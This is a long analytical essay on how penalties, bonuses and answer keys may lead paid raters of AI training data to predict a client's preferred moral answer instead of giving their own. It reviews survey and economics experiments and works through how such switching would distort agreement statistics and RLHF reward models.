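Contractors who rate chatbots today may be in a very different position from workers in Venezuela. Some Project Lily assignments have paid more than $50 an hour, according to IBTimes Australia's *OpenAI Contractors Fired for Using AI on ChatGPT Training Work*. At that rate, a contractor earns the average Venezuelan worker's weekly income in under half an hour. Contractors paid this much probably have better alternatives if a client drops them, though they also have more money to lose.

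The contractors who spoke to Cox in September 2026 described problems other than guessing what the client wants. Three of them worked on OpenAI projects, and two of those three said people had lost their jobs for using AI to do the rating. One contractor called AI use "pretty much the one thing" that gets people removed quickly. If that is accurate, giving an unusual opinion is less risky on these projects than it was on Workerhub. But this is one person's impression, and a contractor can be marked down without being dismissed.

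OpenAI's contractors also check one another for AI use. According to an internal document, these reviewers may not use detection software. They are also told not to explain their suspicions to the person they are reviewing, since that would make AI use easier to hide. Reviewers look for repetitive words, AI-style punctuation and very fast work, so a contractor whose natural writing is formulaic could fail without knowing why. The contractor who admitted to using AI described the work as joyless and said they had needed "a little boost". A label produced with AI in this way records a language model's preference instead of the rater's own judgment or a guess about the client.

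A fourth contractor, who had trained models for several AI companies, told Cox that they sometimes ignored the replies and chose at random. At other times, they chose the worst one to sabotage the training. According to IBTimes Australia, the contractor wasn't sure this made much difference, with hundreds of other people rating too, "but it does feel like I'm getting paid to make AI worse".

This contractor was probably right about the random choices. If 70% of honest raters prefer reply A to reply B, and one rater in ten chooses at random, the share for A falls only to 68%. It falls to 66% if one in ten deliberately picks the reply they think is worse, and to 63% if one in ten enters B because they all believe the client prefers it. That last drop is more than three times as large as the drop from random choices.

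## What experiments on pay, penalties and expectations found

Interviews can show that raters think about the expected answer, but not what they would have entered if nobody had been checking. Researchers can estimate that better by randomly choosing which raters face a bonus or a penalty and comparing the groups' answers. Few have done this with moral questions, and most of the relevant studies are by economists and political scientists who had other aims.

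### Penalties, bonuses and accuracy

*Designing Incentives for Inexpert Human Raters* (2011), by Aaron Shaw, John Horton and Daniel Chen, compared 14 incentive schemes on Mechanical Turk. The workers did content analysis, which means answering set questions about a piece of material, and the researchers scored the workers' answers against their own. The two schemes that improved accuracy most were a penalty for disagreeing with other workers and the Bayesian truth serum. Both make workers think about how others will answer.

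The penalty could have worked in two ways. Workers who feared losing money may have read the material more carefully. Or they may have read it as before and, when unsure, entered the answer they thought most people would give, which on an ordinary question is often the researchers' answer too. Both raise the score, because the researchers' answer is both correct and expected. A client with a factual question may not mind which one happened. On the cancer item, though, a rater who prefers B, the reply that advises hiding the diagnosis for now, may still prefer it after reading more carefully, but may well enter A after thinking about what others will say.

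Performance pay doesn't always improve accuracy. In *Bias in the Loop*, Beck, Eckman and colleagues (2025) asked 2,784 workers on Prolific to check figures that an AI had supposedly copied from companies' greenhouse gas tables. The researchers had written the figures themselves and planted errors in some. Everyone earned £1.95, and a random half could earn another £0.75 if they were among the most accurate 10%. The bonus had no meaningful effect on accuracy.

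Beck and colleagues suggest that the workers were already doing their best, that the bonus was too small, or that winning it seemed unlikely. If extra effort had doubled a worker's chance of winning from 10% to 20%, it would have earned them 7.5 pence on average. Workers caught 82% of the apparent typos in figures, but only 31% of the errors that required them to understand the rules for reporting emissions. This supports the first explanation, because money doesn't help people who can't work out the right answer. Bonuses also made no significant difference to people who labeled photos of building entrances without the full rules.

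We can infer little about moral labels from this null result, because a worker reading an emissions table has no opinion to suppress. Beck and colleagues also cite the 2011 experiment as finding no effect of performance pay. That is a reasonable summary of most of the 14 schemes, but not of the penalty for disagreement.

Another of their findings may matter more for moral labels. Some workers had to type in the correct figure whenever they rejected the AI's. They rejected fewer figures and let more errors through, because agreeing took less work. A client who asks for a written explanation only when a rater departs from a suggested label might get fewer dissenting labels for the same reason, even without penalizing anyone.

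### Paying people to match a moral rating

Economists have deliberately used matching pay on moral questions for more than a decade. In *Identifying Social Norms Using Coordination Games* (2013), Krupka and Weber wanted to measure social norms, which they define as shared perceptions of how people should behave, so they paid participants to match each other's answers rather than give their personal opinions.

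The study's 199 participants, recruited at three American universities, read about a dictator game, in which a person who has $10 can give any whole number of dollars to a stranger who has nothing. They rated each of the 11 possible gifts on a four-point scale from "very socially inappropriate" to "very socially appropriate". The instructions defined "appropriate" as consistent with moral or proper social behaviour. Participants then rated choices in several similar games. At the end, the researchers drew one rating at random, and participants who had given the most common answer in their session won $5 or $10. The scale had no neutral midpoint, because participants might have agreed on it just because it was in the middle.

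The 107 participants who rated this version of the game answered as follows.

| Gift | Very inappropriate | Somewhat inappropriate | Somewhat appropriate | Very appropriate |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| $0 | 82% | 10% | 3% | 5% |
| $5 | 0% | 3% | 14% | 83% |
| $10 | 26% | 13% | 18% | 43% |

People seem to be good at predicting one another's moral ratings, at least on easy cases, and could do so even when the difference was subtle. The other 92 participants read a version in which both people start with $5 and one of them may take money from the other. Taking $3 leaves the two with $8 and $2, as giving $2 does in the original game, but 55% rated the taking "very inappropriate", compared with 35% for the giving. Nobody had told participants that taking is worse than failing to give, so they must have drawn on what they already knew or felt. A rater who shares a client's culture could predict the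 client's answer in the same way, without any guide or feedback.

Krupka and Weber had no unpaid group, so their experiment can't show that the money changed participants' answers. König-Kersting (2025) compared paid and unpaid groups in *On the robustness of social norm elicitation*. He noticed that the original instructions asked participants what they believed but paid them for giving the most common answer. A client who asks raters for their own judgment and then scores them against the majority creates the same conflict.

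He recruited 1,228 Mechanical Turk workers in the United States to rate the 11 gifts. He asked some for their own belief and others to predict what most people believed. He offered some workers a $0.75 bonus, equal to their fixed pay, if a randomly drawn rating matched the most common one, and paid the others only the fixed amount. He also varied how often the screen reminded people of the bonus.

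The ratings were practically the same whether or not workers could earn money by matching. Reminders made no systematic difference. In one of the two rounds, asking workers about most people's beliefs instead of their own changed the ratings of gifts of $0 to $3. This difference did not appear in the second round or among workers who remembered how they were paid.

Of these studies, this one comes closest to testing how matching pay affects sincere moral answers, and it found no effect. But dictator games were unlikely to show one. According to König-Kersting, people's own views of these games are closely aligned with the norm. Someone who thinks an equal split is right, and expects others to think so, has no reason to change their answer. Raters who predict others' answers should therefore give the same ratings as raters who don't.

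Many workers may also have missed the difference between the versions. In the first round, only 52% correctly remembered whether the task was to give their own belief or to predict most people's, about the rate expected from guessing. Only 44% knew what their pay depended on. König-Kersting made the second group answer both questions correctly before starting. Afterwards, 69% still got each one right, but the ratings barely changed.

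The test he used to compare the groups could easily have missed some switching, too, because it mainly detects whether one group's ratings are higher overall. If some workers moved up to the most common rating and others moved down to it, their ratings would bunch together without becoming higher or lower overall, and a client would lose the dissenting labels on both sides.

Other comparisons of matching pay with no pay mostly agree with his. In *Elicitation of normative and fairness judgments*, Veselý (2015) had people rate offers in an ultimatum game, in which the other player can refuse the offer and leave both with nothing. The ratings were virtually the same with and without matching pay. *Incentivizing social norm elicitation* (Fallucchi, Fromell and Nosenzo, 2026) is the largest project, with three studies and 5,114 people in all. It also reviews four earlier experiments, including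 those by Veselý and König-Kersting, and reports that none found much difference.

In the first study, 1,105 people in the UK rated three short stories: a doctor ignores a beggar, a drug company raises a price when demand grows, and a student walks off with a lost wallet. Everyone had to predict the most common rating, but only half could earn £1 for each correct prediction. The two groups differed little in their ratings of the doctor or of the student.

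For the drug company story, the average rating was −0.79 without pay and −0.87 with it, on a scale from −1 (very inappropriate) to 1 (very appropriate). The difference is about a fifth of a standard deviation. The researchers had predicted the opposite, that thinking about money would make people more tolerant of profit-seeking, so under their one-sided test the result does not support the hypothesis. But the difference is too large to attribute easily to chance, and the paid ratings also varied less. Perhaps the bonus made people try harder to give the answer that most others would give. This explanation was proposed after the fact and is based on one story out of three, so it needs a new test before anyone relies on it.

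Their second study gave participants a personal reason to dissent. The 2,512 participants copied out strings of letters and numbers and then learned that they had done better or worse than somebody else. They rated how appropriate most people would find it to give a £0.50 bonus to the better performer. The first two waves did not pay people for matching the most common rating, and those who would lose the bonus rated this rule as less appropriate than those who would win it did. The gap was negligible in the first wave of 484 people and small but statistically significant in the second wave of 1,020. In the third wave, people could earn £1 for matching the most common rating, and the gap disappeared.

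Fallucchi and colleagues see this as an argument for matching pay, because self-interest had distorted people's reports of the norm. In an earlier experiment consistent with this view, *Identifying social norms using coordination games*, Erkut, Nosenzo and Sefton (2015) found that the giver, the receiver and a neutral observer rated gifts alike under matching pay. A client who wants to know what different kinds of users really think should be more worried, because if £1 can remove a difference that comes from having something at stake, it might also remove one that comes from religion or experience. But everyone in the second study had to predict other people's ratings, with or without the bonus, so the result doesn't show that people asked for their own opinion would give it up.

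Bašic and Verrina (2020), in *Personal norms — and not only social norms — shape economic behavior*, measured both what people personally considered right and what they thought others considered right. The two were distinct in a range of economic games, and each helped predict what people did. Catola (2021), in *Personal norms in the online public good game*, found that personal norms predicted contributions to a shared pot better than social norms did. Ratings collected by paying people to match others' answers therefore can't stand in for personal views in general, even if the two coincide in a simple dictator game.

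### Telling people what the researchers want

Other studies test whether people change their answers just to please the researcher. In this behavior, called an experimenter demand effect, participants work out what the researcher hopes to find and help to produce it. Raters who want to please a client might behave similarly.

Mummolo and Peterson (2018), in *Demand Effects in Survey Experiments*, repeated five well-known experiments with more than 12,000 people and told some of them the hypothesis in advance. In one, participants decide whether the United States should attack a country developing nuclear weapons, and the hypothesis is that people are less willing to attack a democracy. In another, participants read about a welfare recipient who is either lazy or unlucky, then judge whether to restrict welfare. Both questions are political but also involve moral judgment.

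Knowing the hypothesis did not make people confirm it. Inventing a justification for the opposite hypothesis didn't move their answers toward it either, so the null result can't be explained by everybody already answering as the researchers hoped.

Money sometimes made a difference. In the last three surveys, the researchers told some participants the hypothesis and promised them $0.25 if their answers supported it. Among Mechanical Turk workers, this increased the effect of describing the country as a democracy by 14 percentage points and the effect of describing the welfare recipient as unlucky by 5 points, though the second increase was only borderline statistically significant. Participants from the survey company Qualtrics didn't respond to the bonus, and it had no detectable effect on average across all the experiments that offered it.

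Mummolo and Peterson conclude that worries about demand effects are largely exaggerated. Their evidence is strong for surveys that pay everyone the same. The 14-point change is more relevant to raters, because a small bonus changed what some experienced online workers said about going to war. However, the researchers had told the workers exactly which answers would earn the bonus, which a client who wants honest opinions wouldn't do on purpose.

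Inattention probably explains part of the null result. Many participants couldn't pick out the hypothesis from a list a few minutes after reading it, and the Qualtrics participants did worse than the Mechanical Turk workers. The blog post *Hey participants in survey experiments aren't paying attention* (2019) discusses a similar objection from a researcher named Sood. People who ignore the questions will also ignore hints about the desired answer, so a survey can be free of demand effects even if many of its answers aren't sincere. A rater who could lose a job over a few gold items is likely to read more closely.

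The experiments also compared the gap in answers between two versions of a question, which is slightly different from what a client needs to know. If learning what the researchers wanted had made everybody 10 points more willing to attack both kinds of country, the gap would have stayed the same. Raters who believe that a client likes candour could shift their labels in this way, by favouring the candid reply on every item.

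de Quidt, Haushofer and Roth (2017), in the working paper *Measuring and Bounding Experimenter Demand*, measured such shifts directly. They asked about 19,000 people to make decisions in 11 standard tasks, such as dividing money or choosing between risks. They told some participants "you will do us a favor" by choosing a higher number than they normally would, and told others the same about a lower number. If these requests are stronger than any hint in an ordinary experiment, the choice people would make without any pressure must lie between the two groups' averages. The distance between the averages then limits how far demand effects could have moved the results.

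When researchers asked people to choose higher or lower as a favour, the gap between the two groups ranged from about 0.25 standard deviations, for effort at a paid task, to about 1, for money returned to a player who had trusted them with it. When the researchers said only that they expected higher or lower choices, the gap shrank to between 0.1 and 0.3. In de Quidt and colleagues' published version (2018), the bounds on demand effects average 0.13 standard deviations, and the researchers call typical effects "probably modest".

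A hypothetical example shows what these figures could mean for labels. Two groups of raters would each split evenly between replies A and B, and the strength of their preferences follows a bell curve. If pressure in opposite directions moved the groups 0.13 standard deviations apart, 47% would choose A in one group and 53% in the other. If they were 1 standard deviation apart, the shares would be 31% and 69%. A client could accept the first difference, but the second would make the labels useless for measuring raters' opinions.

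de Quidt and colleagues also found that only about 5% of people did the opposite of what the researchers asked. Rebellious raters are therefore unlikely to cancel out the obliging ones.

In a later review of the evidence, *How Serious Are Experimenter Demand Effects?*, de Quidt, Vesterlund and Wilson (2026) concluded that these effects have limited potential impact in ordinary experiments and that good design normally deals with them. In their third study, Fallucchi and colleagues similarly found that the researcher's sex made no difference when 1,497 people saw either a male or a female researcher before rating behaviour on which people expect men and women to disagree. These results count against the idea that people habitually change their moral answers to suit whoever is asking. However, none of these researchers threatened to reject participants' work, so the results don't cover clients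 who reject work.

### One-off surveys and repeated work

The sums in these experiments were small, particularly for any single answer. The table shows the most that one answer could earn on average, given the chance that the researchers would randomly select it for payment.

| Study | Most that one answer could earn | How people could know the expected answer | Did the money change answers? |
|---|---|---|---|
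| Krupka and Weber | 9 to 15 cents | By guessing | No unpaid group |
| König-Kersting | 7 cents | By guessing | No |
| Mummolo and Peterson | 25 cents | The researchers told them | Sometimes, by up to 14 points |
| Fallucchi and colleagues, first study | £1 | By guessing | Slightly, in one story of three |

In the payoff example with a $20 loss and a one-in-ten chance of a check, an expected $2 was at stake on each answer. For some of the Venezuelan workers, a ban meant losing their only income. But the amount of money can't be the whole explanation. 25 cents had a clearer effect in one study than £1 did in another, and the people who changed their answers for 25 cents knew which answer to enter.

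Raters who stay on a project for weeks can learn which answers the client prefers. They see explanations for the gold items they missed, receive corrections from reviewers and compare notes with colleagues. Survey participants usually answer a few questions once and get no feedback in time to adjust their answers. Someone who starts a rating job without knowing what the client thinks about cancer disclosure may have a fairly good idea after three corrections.

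Even the groups offered no bonus in these experiments were under some pressure. Mechanical Turk workers had approval rates to protect, as Mummolo and Peterson point out, so some may have given safe answers anyway. In that case, the experiments would measure only the effect of adding a little more pressure, and would underestimate the effect of quality control as a whole.

Repeated work could also make raters less inclined to predict the client's preferred answer. They may discover that reviewers rarely look at moral items, or become too bored to think about the client. An experienced rater with a secure position may feel freer to disagree than a newcomer. The effect of a 25-cent bonus is therefore a poor basis for estimating the effect of a salary. These experiments make it plausible that checks change moral labels, but they don't show how large the change would be on a real project.

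### The missing experiment

None of these studies varied both the type of instructions (descriptive or prescriptive) and the penalties on contested moral items. Röttger and colleagues varied the instructions without penalizing anyone. The 2011 study varied the penalties, but its task was content analysis. König-Kersting varied both the question and the pay. However, neither question gave people a written standard to apply, he offered a bonus instead of a penalty, and people's own views of the items were already close to the norm.

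An experiment to settle the matter would need items on which people disagree, such as the two replies about the mother's diagnosis. Researchers would randomly assign raters to six groups. Half the raters would give their own judgment, and the other half would apply a written standard that favours candour. Within each half, a third would face no checks, a third would lose pay for departing from an answer key that favours candour, and a third would lose pay for departing from one that favours hiding the diagnosis.

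| Instruction | No checks | Key favours candour | Key favours hiding the diagnosis |
|---|---|---|---|
| Give your own judgment | Shows how opinion divides | Shows whether labels move towards candour | Shows whether labels move the other way |
| Apply the written standard | Shows how well raters apply the standard unaided | Shows whether checks improve compliance | Shows whether raters follow the standard or the checker |

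The earlier experiments on accuracy lacked two opposite keys. If penalties only make raters more careful, the raters who give their own judgment should produce similar labels under both keys. If their labels instead follow the key in each direction, greater care can't explain the difference. The researchers should also include some items with an undisputed answer, such as a choice between a helpful reply and an insult, to measure whether penalties improve care as well.

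Labels that follow the key could still be sincere, because a correction can change a rater's mind, as it did for the reviewer in Buenos Aires who decided she had been wrong. To find out, a different research team could ask the same raters for their opinions before and after the job, anonymously and for a flat fee. A rater who preferred B before the job, entered A during it and prefers B again afterwards was giving the expected answer, while one who now prefers A has probably changed their mind. The researchers would also have to let raters who fail the checks finish the job, or they would mistake the removal of dissenters for raters switching their answers.

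The experiment would be large but feasible. To have the usual 80% chance of detecting a difference between 50% and 60% choosing A, it would need about 385 raters per group if each contributes one label, or roughly 2,300 in all. The researchers might have to give the opinion survey to about 6,000 people, because some would drop out before the job. When Beck and colleagues invited people back a week after a survey, only 39% completed the second task.

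Making the penalties realistic is harder. Researchers can't ethically threaten someone's livelihood over an honest opinion, and the threat can do harm even if they secretly plan to refund every penalty. A vendor could run a gentler experiment on an existing project by removing the contested gold items for a randomly chosen half of its raters. If both halves labeled the same new items and the vendor kept everyone's answers, any lasting difference would show how much those gold items had been changing the labels.

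## What happens to moral labels when raters predict

Nobody has measured how often raters on real projects enter the answer they think the client wants, but we can calculate how this would affect the labels.

When raters predict the client's preferred answer, their labels are evidence about how they imagine the client rather than about their own judgment. They base this on a few gold items, some corrections and perhaps a guide from other workers. Often predicting doesn't change the label. Suppose reply A advises telling the mother about her cancer and reply B advises hiding the diagnosis for now. A rater who would tell her, and thinks the client would too, chooses A whether judging or predicting. The label changes when a rater prefers B but enters A because they think the client prefers it.

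### How the guess can be wrong

Raters may misjudge which answer the client prefers. Raters on the *BeaverTails* project departed from the researchers' standard at first, even though the researchers wanted them to learn it. Raters who must infer an unwritten preference from a few corrections would probably do worse.

The guess may also be out of date. If a client changes its policy in March, raters may keep giving February's answer until a checker corrects them. This could happen on Project Lily, where one reviewer reportedly said that the guidelines keep changing, but none of the studies so far counted labels that followed an old policy. In *Whose Values, Which Contexts, and What Signals?*, Yao, Hwang and colleagues (2026) suspect that people's idea of what their community expects may similarly lag behind what its members now believe, though they don't measure the lag.

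Raters may also label more cautiously than the client would. Suppose a rater considers a reply acceptable and thinks there is only a 30% chance that the client would call it harmful. If the rater is penalized three times as heavily for missing a harmful reply as for a false alarm, "harmful" is the safer label, because 0.3 × 3 is more than 0.7 × 1. The rater then enters a label that they disagree with and expect the client to disagree with too. This is an inference from the incentives, and the one relevant interview suggests the opposite. Gonzalo, who labeled posts in Venezuela, expected his client to be less strict about hate speech than he was.

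Researchers have observed some raters misreading a client's standard and others noticing that the client disagrees with them. It is plausible that raters also make outdated or overcautious guesses, but this remains an inference.

### A 60/40 split that looks like 88/12

Suppose that 60 of 100 raters prefer reply A and 40 prefer B, but all of them believe that the client prefers A. If 70% (an illustrative figure) of those who prefer B choose A anyway, 28 raters switch, and the client receives 88 labels for A and 12 for B.

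| | Raters' own judgments | Labels the client receives |
|---|---|---|
| Share for A | 60% | 88% |
| Chance that two raters agree | 0.52 | 0.79 |
| Chance that five raters are unanimous | 9% | 53% |
| Chance that a majority of five chooses A | 68% | 99% |
| Gap in reward that fits the labels best | 0.41 | 1.99 |

The chance that two raters agree rises from 52% (0.6² + 0.4²) to 79% (0.88² + 0.12²). Correcting for chance agreement doesn't reveal the problem. If the client has many items like this one, and the expected answer is A on half of them and B on the rest, chance agreement is 50% and kappa rises from 0.04 to 0.58. A client who judges the data by kappa would think it had improved greatly.

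The gap in reward between replies A and B is ln(0.6/0.4) under the raters' own judgments and ln(0.88/0.12) under the labels the client receives. In the usual version of RLHF, the developer rewards the chatbot for high scores but penalises it for drifting from its original behaviour. The best trade-off multiplies the chatbot's original odds of giving A over B by e^(gap/β), where β is the strength of the penalty. If the chatbot starts out equally likely to give either reply and β is 0.5, training on the raters' own judgments would make it give reply A 69% of the time. Training on the client's labels would raise that to 98%, leaving only 2% for reply B, which 40% of the raters preferred.

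The calculation assumes that the reward model is trained on enough labels to learn the gap accurately. If only one rater labels each comparison, as in most of the InstructGPT data, the model has to learn the gap from many similar comparisons.

The effect is worse if the raters have guessed wrong. Suppose they believe that the client prefers B, although it has no view, and 70% of the 60 who prefer A switch. The client then receives 18 labels for A and 82 for B, which reverses the majority and reflects neither the raters' opinions nor any view of the client's. Two raters would still agree 70% of the time, compared with 52% if everyone had answered honestly.

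A client who sees 88 labels for A can't work backwards to the raters' opinions. If a share t of the raters really prefer A and a share s of the others switch, the share of labels for A is t + (1 − t)s. Many combinations give 88%:

| Raters who really prefer A | Dissenters who switch |
|---|---|
| 88% | None |
| 80% | 40% |
| 70% | 60% |
| 60% | 70% |
| 50% | 76% |

The first row is an honest near-consensus, while in the last row the raters' own views are evenly divided. The chance that two raters agree (0.79), the kappa and the reward model's gap are the same in every row because they depend only on the 88/12 split. Hiring more raters only makes the client more certain of the 88%. Screening out dissenters could also produce this split without any rater switching.

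Some of the labels used to train a chatbot have little to do with morality. Yao and colleagues studied PRISM, a dataset in which people chatted with AI models and scored the replies. They classified the reasons people gave for preferring one reply in conversations about values or controversial subjects. Only 11.4% of the explanations mentioned agreement with the reply's values, while 55.7% mentioned helpfulness. Predicting the client's moral views may therefore affect fewer labels than the example suggests. But if sincere moral preferences decide only a small share of the choices, fewer predicted answers are needed to outnumber them.

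### Inconsistent raters and consistent predictors

Ghafouri and colleagues found a different fault in PRISM and in PluriHarms, a dataset in which people rated how harmful prompts were from 0 to 100. Some raters didn't seem to have a stable opinion. One PRISM participant scored the same polite greeting from a chatbot 10, 50 and 100 on three occasions. A PluriHarms rater gave 100 to a request for help overriding a nuclear reactor's safety systems and 0 to a reworded version. On three pairs of prompts that the researchers considered equivalent, 16.7% of raters' paired scores differed by more than 30 points.

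They then used the inconsistency ratio to examine whether this matters for judgments of harm. The ratio is the variance of a rater's scores for all the prompts on one theme, such as privacy, divided by the variance of random sets of the same rater's scores. A ratio near 1 means the rater's scores vary about as much within a theme as they do in general.

Filtering raters by this ratio changed the majority verdict on 18.6% of prompts. The detailed results come from a simulation that repeatedly drew five raters at a time. Compared with drawing from all raters, drawing only from the more consistent half changed the verdict on 17 prompts, and drawing only from the less consistent half changed it on 11. It isn't clear how the 18.6% follows from these counts.

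The reported 13.2-point shift in average ratings is the gap between the more consistent half of the raters, who gave higher scores, and the less consistent half. If the halves are the same size, dropping the less consistent one would raise the overall average by about half that, or 6.6 points, which is still a substantial change.

Repeating items would catch a rater who answers inconsistently, but not one who consistently predicts the client's answer. A rater with no settled view about the mother might choose A on Monday and B on Friday. A rater who has concluded that the client likes candour chooses A on both days, however the client words the question. Ghafouri and colleagues acknowledge a similar limit in their checks, which can't detect raters who consistently interpret a word like "helpful" differently from everyone else. A rater who consistently reads "Which reply do you prefer?" as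 "Which reply does the client prefer?" would pass for the same reason.

Raters who predict may even get better inconsistency ratios than raters who judge each prompt. Suppose five prompts concern privacy, and some are much worse than others. A rater who thinks about each one gives them 20, 90, 40, 85 and 60, which have a variance of 704. If random sets of this rater's scores have a variance of 800, the ratio is 0.88. Another rater has decided that the client wants everything about privacy flagged and gives all five prompts 95. As long as this rater's scores vary on other themes, the ratio is 0, which counts as a sign of a well-structured preference under the test.

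This makes it harder to interpret the finding that consistent raters are stricter. They may have firmer moral convictions, but some might have guessed that researchers studying harmful prompts want high scores, and kept giving them. Nothing in the data suggests that they did, but a measure of consistency can't rule it out.

Some predictors would fail the test. A rater whose guess changes after every correction will contradict their earlier answers and look as if they had no opinion. Having no opinion can also lead a rater to predict, because somebody without a view on cancer disclosure has no answer of their own to set aside when they enter the expected one. A client who penalises unstable answers might turn inconsistent raters into predictors, since a simple idea of what the client wants is easier to apply twice than a half-formed opinion.

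### What moral datasets asked for

For some well-known moral datasets, researchers openly asked people to predict, and they often wanted consensus. *Aligning AI With Shared Human Values* (Hendrycks, Burns and colleagues, 2020) introduced ETHICS, a set of more than 130,000 examples for testing whether language models know basic moral concepts. In one task, workers wrote two scenarios and ranked them by how pleasant they would be from the perspective of "a typical person from the US". The researchers trained models on these rankings with the formula used for reward models, so the models learned the workers' predictions about a typical American, as the researchers intended.

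The researchers also removed disagreement on purpose. They had other workers relabel the examples and threw out examples with low agreement. They avoided divisive topics such as mercy killing and capital punishment. They took longer stories from a Reddit forum where people ask whether they were in the wrong, but kept only posts with at least 100 votes and 95% agreement. If opinion on the mother's diagnosis is split 60/40, a post about her would almost certainly be excluded.

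Filtering items by rater agreement was reasonable for ETHICS as a test of whether models know that breaking into a building is usually wrong. But agreement among paid workers is a less reliable filter if they predict the client's preferred answer instead of giving their own. Suppose a researcher keeps an item when at least four of five raters agree. An item on which opinion is split 60/40 passes 42% of the time if all raters give their own opinion. If 70% of those in the minority give the majority answer because they think the client prefers it, the item passes 89% of the time. A filter meant to remove contested items then keeps most of them and makes them look settled. There is no evidence that this happened in ETHICS.

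English speakers in the United States, Canada and Britain labeled the everyday morality examples in ETHICS, and annotators in India matched 93.9% of those labels. Hendrycks and colleagues see the mismatches as a sign of some cultural disagreement. The match rate doesn't measure how far the countries differ on contested questions, because the researchers had left those out.

They did collect about 1,000 contentious Reddit posts separately, to test whether models could tell them from clear-cut ones. Three models scored between 56% and 69% on a measure where guessing scores 50%. Those models are long obsolete, but developers still can't teach a chatbot to recognise contested questions using labels that have had the disagreement removed.

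Forbes, Hwang and colleagues (2020), in *Social Chemistry 101*, wanted to keep controversial opinions. Workers read about situations and wrote 292,000 rules of thumb, such as "It is rude to run a blender at 5am". For each rule, a worker then recorded how good or bad the action was according to the rule rather than their own judgment. Workers separately estimated what portion of people probably agree, with options from under 1% to over 90%.

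Asking separately about agreement is a good idea because later users can see that the worker was predicting. But Forbes and colleagues also say that workers can use this question to mark their disagreement with a rule, which confuses a worker's own view with their estimate of other people's views. A worker might believe that 80% of people think it wrong to hide a diagnosis and still disagree with them. If this worker answers the question as worded, their own view isn't recorded anywhere.

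The rules can also favor one side. *Towards Explaining Subjective Ground of Individuals on Social Media* (2022) used the situations from Reddit. Many had only a few rules, and in most of those cases the rules supported only one side. The researchers created the missing side by replacing words of judgment with their opposites, turning "it is okay" into something like "it is wrong". This gives a model both positions to learn from, but it doesn't show that anybody holds the created one.

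*Scruples* (2020) did not use paid raters for its main collection. It took 32,766 personal stories and 626,714 verdicts from an online community and recorded how many people gave each verdict, not just the most common one. These people had no client who could reject their work, though they may still have wanted other members' approval. The median story had eight verdicts, too few to estimate a split precisely. If 60% of the community would take one side, the share in a random group of eight would typically be off by about 17 percentage points.

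Merging such datasets makes it easy for users to lose track of what the raters were answering. Delphi was an AI system from the Allen Institute for AI that gave moral verdicts on short descriptions of actions. According to *Can Machines Learn Morality?* (2021), its developers compiled its training data, the Commonsense Norm Bank, from existing sources. *Unsupervised Elicitation of Moral Values from Language Models* (2026) explains that these sources included ETHICS and Social Chemistry 101, and that the developers converted them all to one question-and-answer format. It describes the result as a corpus of human moral judgments. This is a fair short description, but some entries began as a worker's transcription of a rule and others passed a filter for agreement, and a model can't distinguish them when they all share one format.

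Researchers building newer datasets still aim for agreement where they need a single correct answer. *EgoNormia* (Rezaei, Fu and colleagues, 2025) asks AI models to choose the most appropriate action in 1,853 questions about video clips. Two people checked each question, and the researchers dealt with disagreements themselves. They rejected 58.3% of the initial material, partly because AI filters found questions that were nonsensical or too easy. People answered 92.4% of the final questions correctly, but that partly reflects which questions the researchers kept.

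### Two answers from each person

Yao and colleagues did much more to separate opinion from prediction. For their dataset, Re³Culture, they recruited more than 700 people in China, Japan, South Korea and Singapore and collected about 6,400 responses to value-laden questions, such as whether a person should avoid the spotlight. Each participant first reported what they believed their community expects, even if they disagreed, and then gave their own view.

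Reviewers checked every response against a scorecard. An answer about the community passed if it reflected widely accepted values. It was acceptable if the view wasn't mainstream but an identifiable group held it. It failed if it was clearly inaccurate, stereotypical or "only a very small minority viewpoint", and the participant then had to revise it.

Only the answers about the community were graded by how widely people accept them, and there an eccentric answer can be wrong. The same grading would ruin a survey of personal opinions. The reviewers still had to decide what counts as mainstream, so an answer passed if the participant's estimate of the community's values didn't clash with a reviewer's. If both held the same outdated idea, the check wouldn't catch it.

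Reviewers didn't grade the personal answers by how widely people accept them, which protects dissenters, but another rule could penalize people who agree with their community. Participants failed if more than 80% of their personal answers were highly similar to their answers about the community, and a share between 60% and 80% triggered a review. The rule presumably targets people who copy the first answer into the second box. But someone who sincerely agrees with the community on 10 of 12 responses has a similarity rate of 83% and fails. To get below 60% and avoid a review, they would have to feign disagreement on three of those answers.

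Nothing suggests that participants invented disagreements, but the rule could exaggerate the difference that Yao and colleagues report between personal and community answers. They also found a difference in the participants' questionnaires, where the rule doesn't apply, so the rule probably isn't the whole explanation.

When the researchers had language models imitate people from each culture, the models' answers were nearly always closer to the community answers than to the personal ones. A client who replaces raters with such a model may therefore still get a prediction of what people are supposed to think.

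### Protection from raters' prejudice

Someone could reply that raters' own judgments aren't always worth preserving. Some raters are prejudiced, and a client who asks how they feel about a post insulting a minority will collect that prejudice and train a model on it. Enforcing a fixed standard stops raters from deciding who deserves protection based on whom they like. On this view, the checks are working as intended when a rater hides a bigoted opinion to keep the job.

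This seems right for a platform that has to decide which posts to remove. Suppose 30 of 100 raters consider a hateful post acceptable because they dislike its target. If the written standard clearly covers the post and 90% of these raters follow it, only 3 will label the post acceptable. Röttger and colleagues' experiment makes such compliance plausible.

But raters can follow a bad standard just as obediently. Suppose the client's rules say that insults against this minority don't count, and 90% of the other 70 raters comply. Then 93 of the 100 raters label the post acceptable, although only 30 think it is. Something like this happened in the image task that Miceli and Posada describe, where the client told workers not to count antisemitic content as racist. A fixed standard can therefore protect the minority, as in the first case, or harm it, as in this one, depending on its content.

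The reply also gives little support for relying on unwritten expectations. Outsiders can object to a written standard that leaves a group out, but they can't see an expected answer that exists only in a rater's head. A prejudiced rater may well imagine a client who shares the prejudice, although none of these studies tested this. Yao and colleagues warn that people's reports of what their community expects can reproduce stereotypes and overlook less visible members. If most raters share a prejudice, a client who scores raters against the majority will penalise those who don't share it.

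Checks can also exclude the views of the people the standard is supposed to protect. Gonzalo expected his client to reject the answer he thought a Latino would give. On the Re³Culture scorecard, stereotypes and very small minority views receive the same failing grade. A view common among Singapore's small Eurasian community should be acceptable, since Eurasians are an identifiable group, but only if the reviewer knows they hold it.

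A client that wants to know what people think needs labels that reflect their prejudices too. If it learns that 30% of its raters consider a prejudiced post acceptable, it can still refuse to train on those labels and explain why. If the raters hide their opinions, the client might conclude that hardly anyone holds the prejudice and stop looking for it in the rest of its data.

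## Checking care without marking opinions wrong

A client that stops penalizing disagreement still has to find the raters who click without reading. It also needs to know whether the labels record the raters' opinions, a policy, or guesses about the client's preferred answer. Several procedures can help, though few have been tested much on moral labels.

### Asking three questions instead of one

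A client can ask separately for the three answers that a single label mixes up. For the two replies about the mother's cancer, the questions could be these:

| Question | What it records | What the client can score |
|---|---|---|
| Which reply do you think is better? | The rater's own judgment | Nothing |
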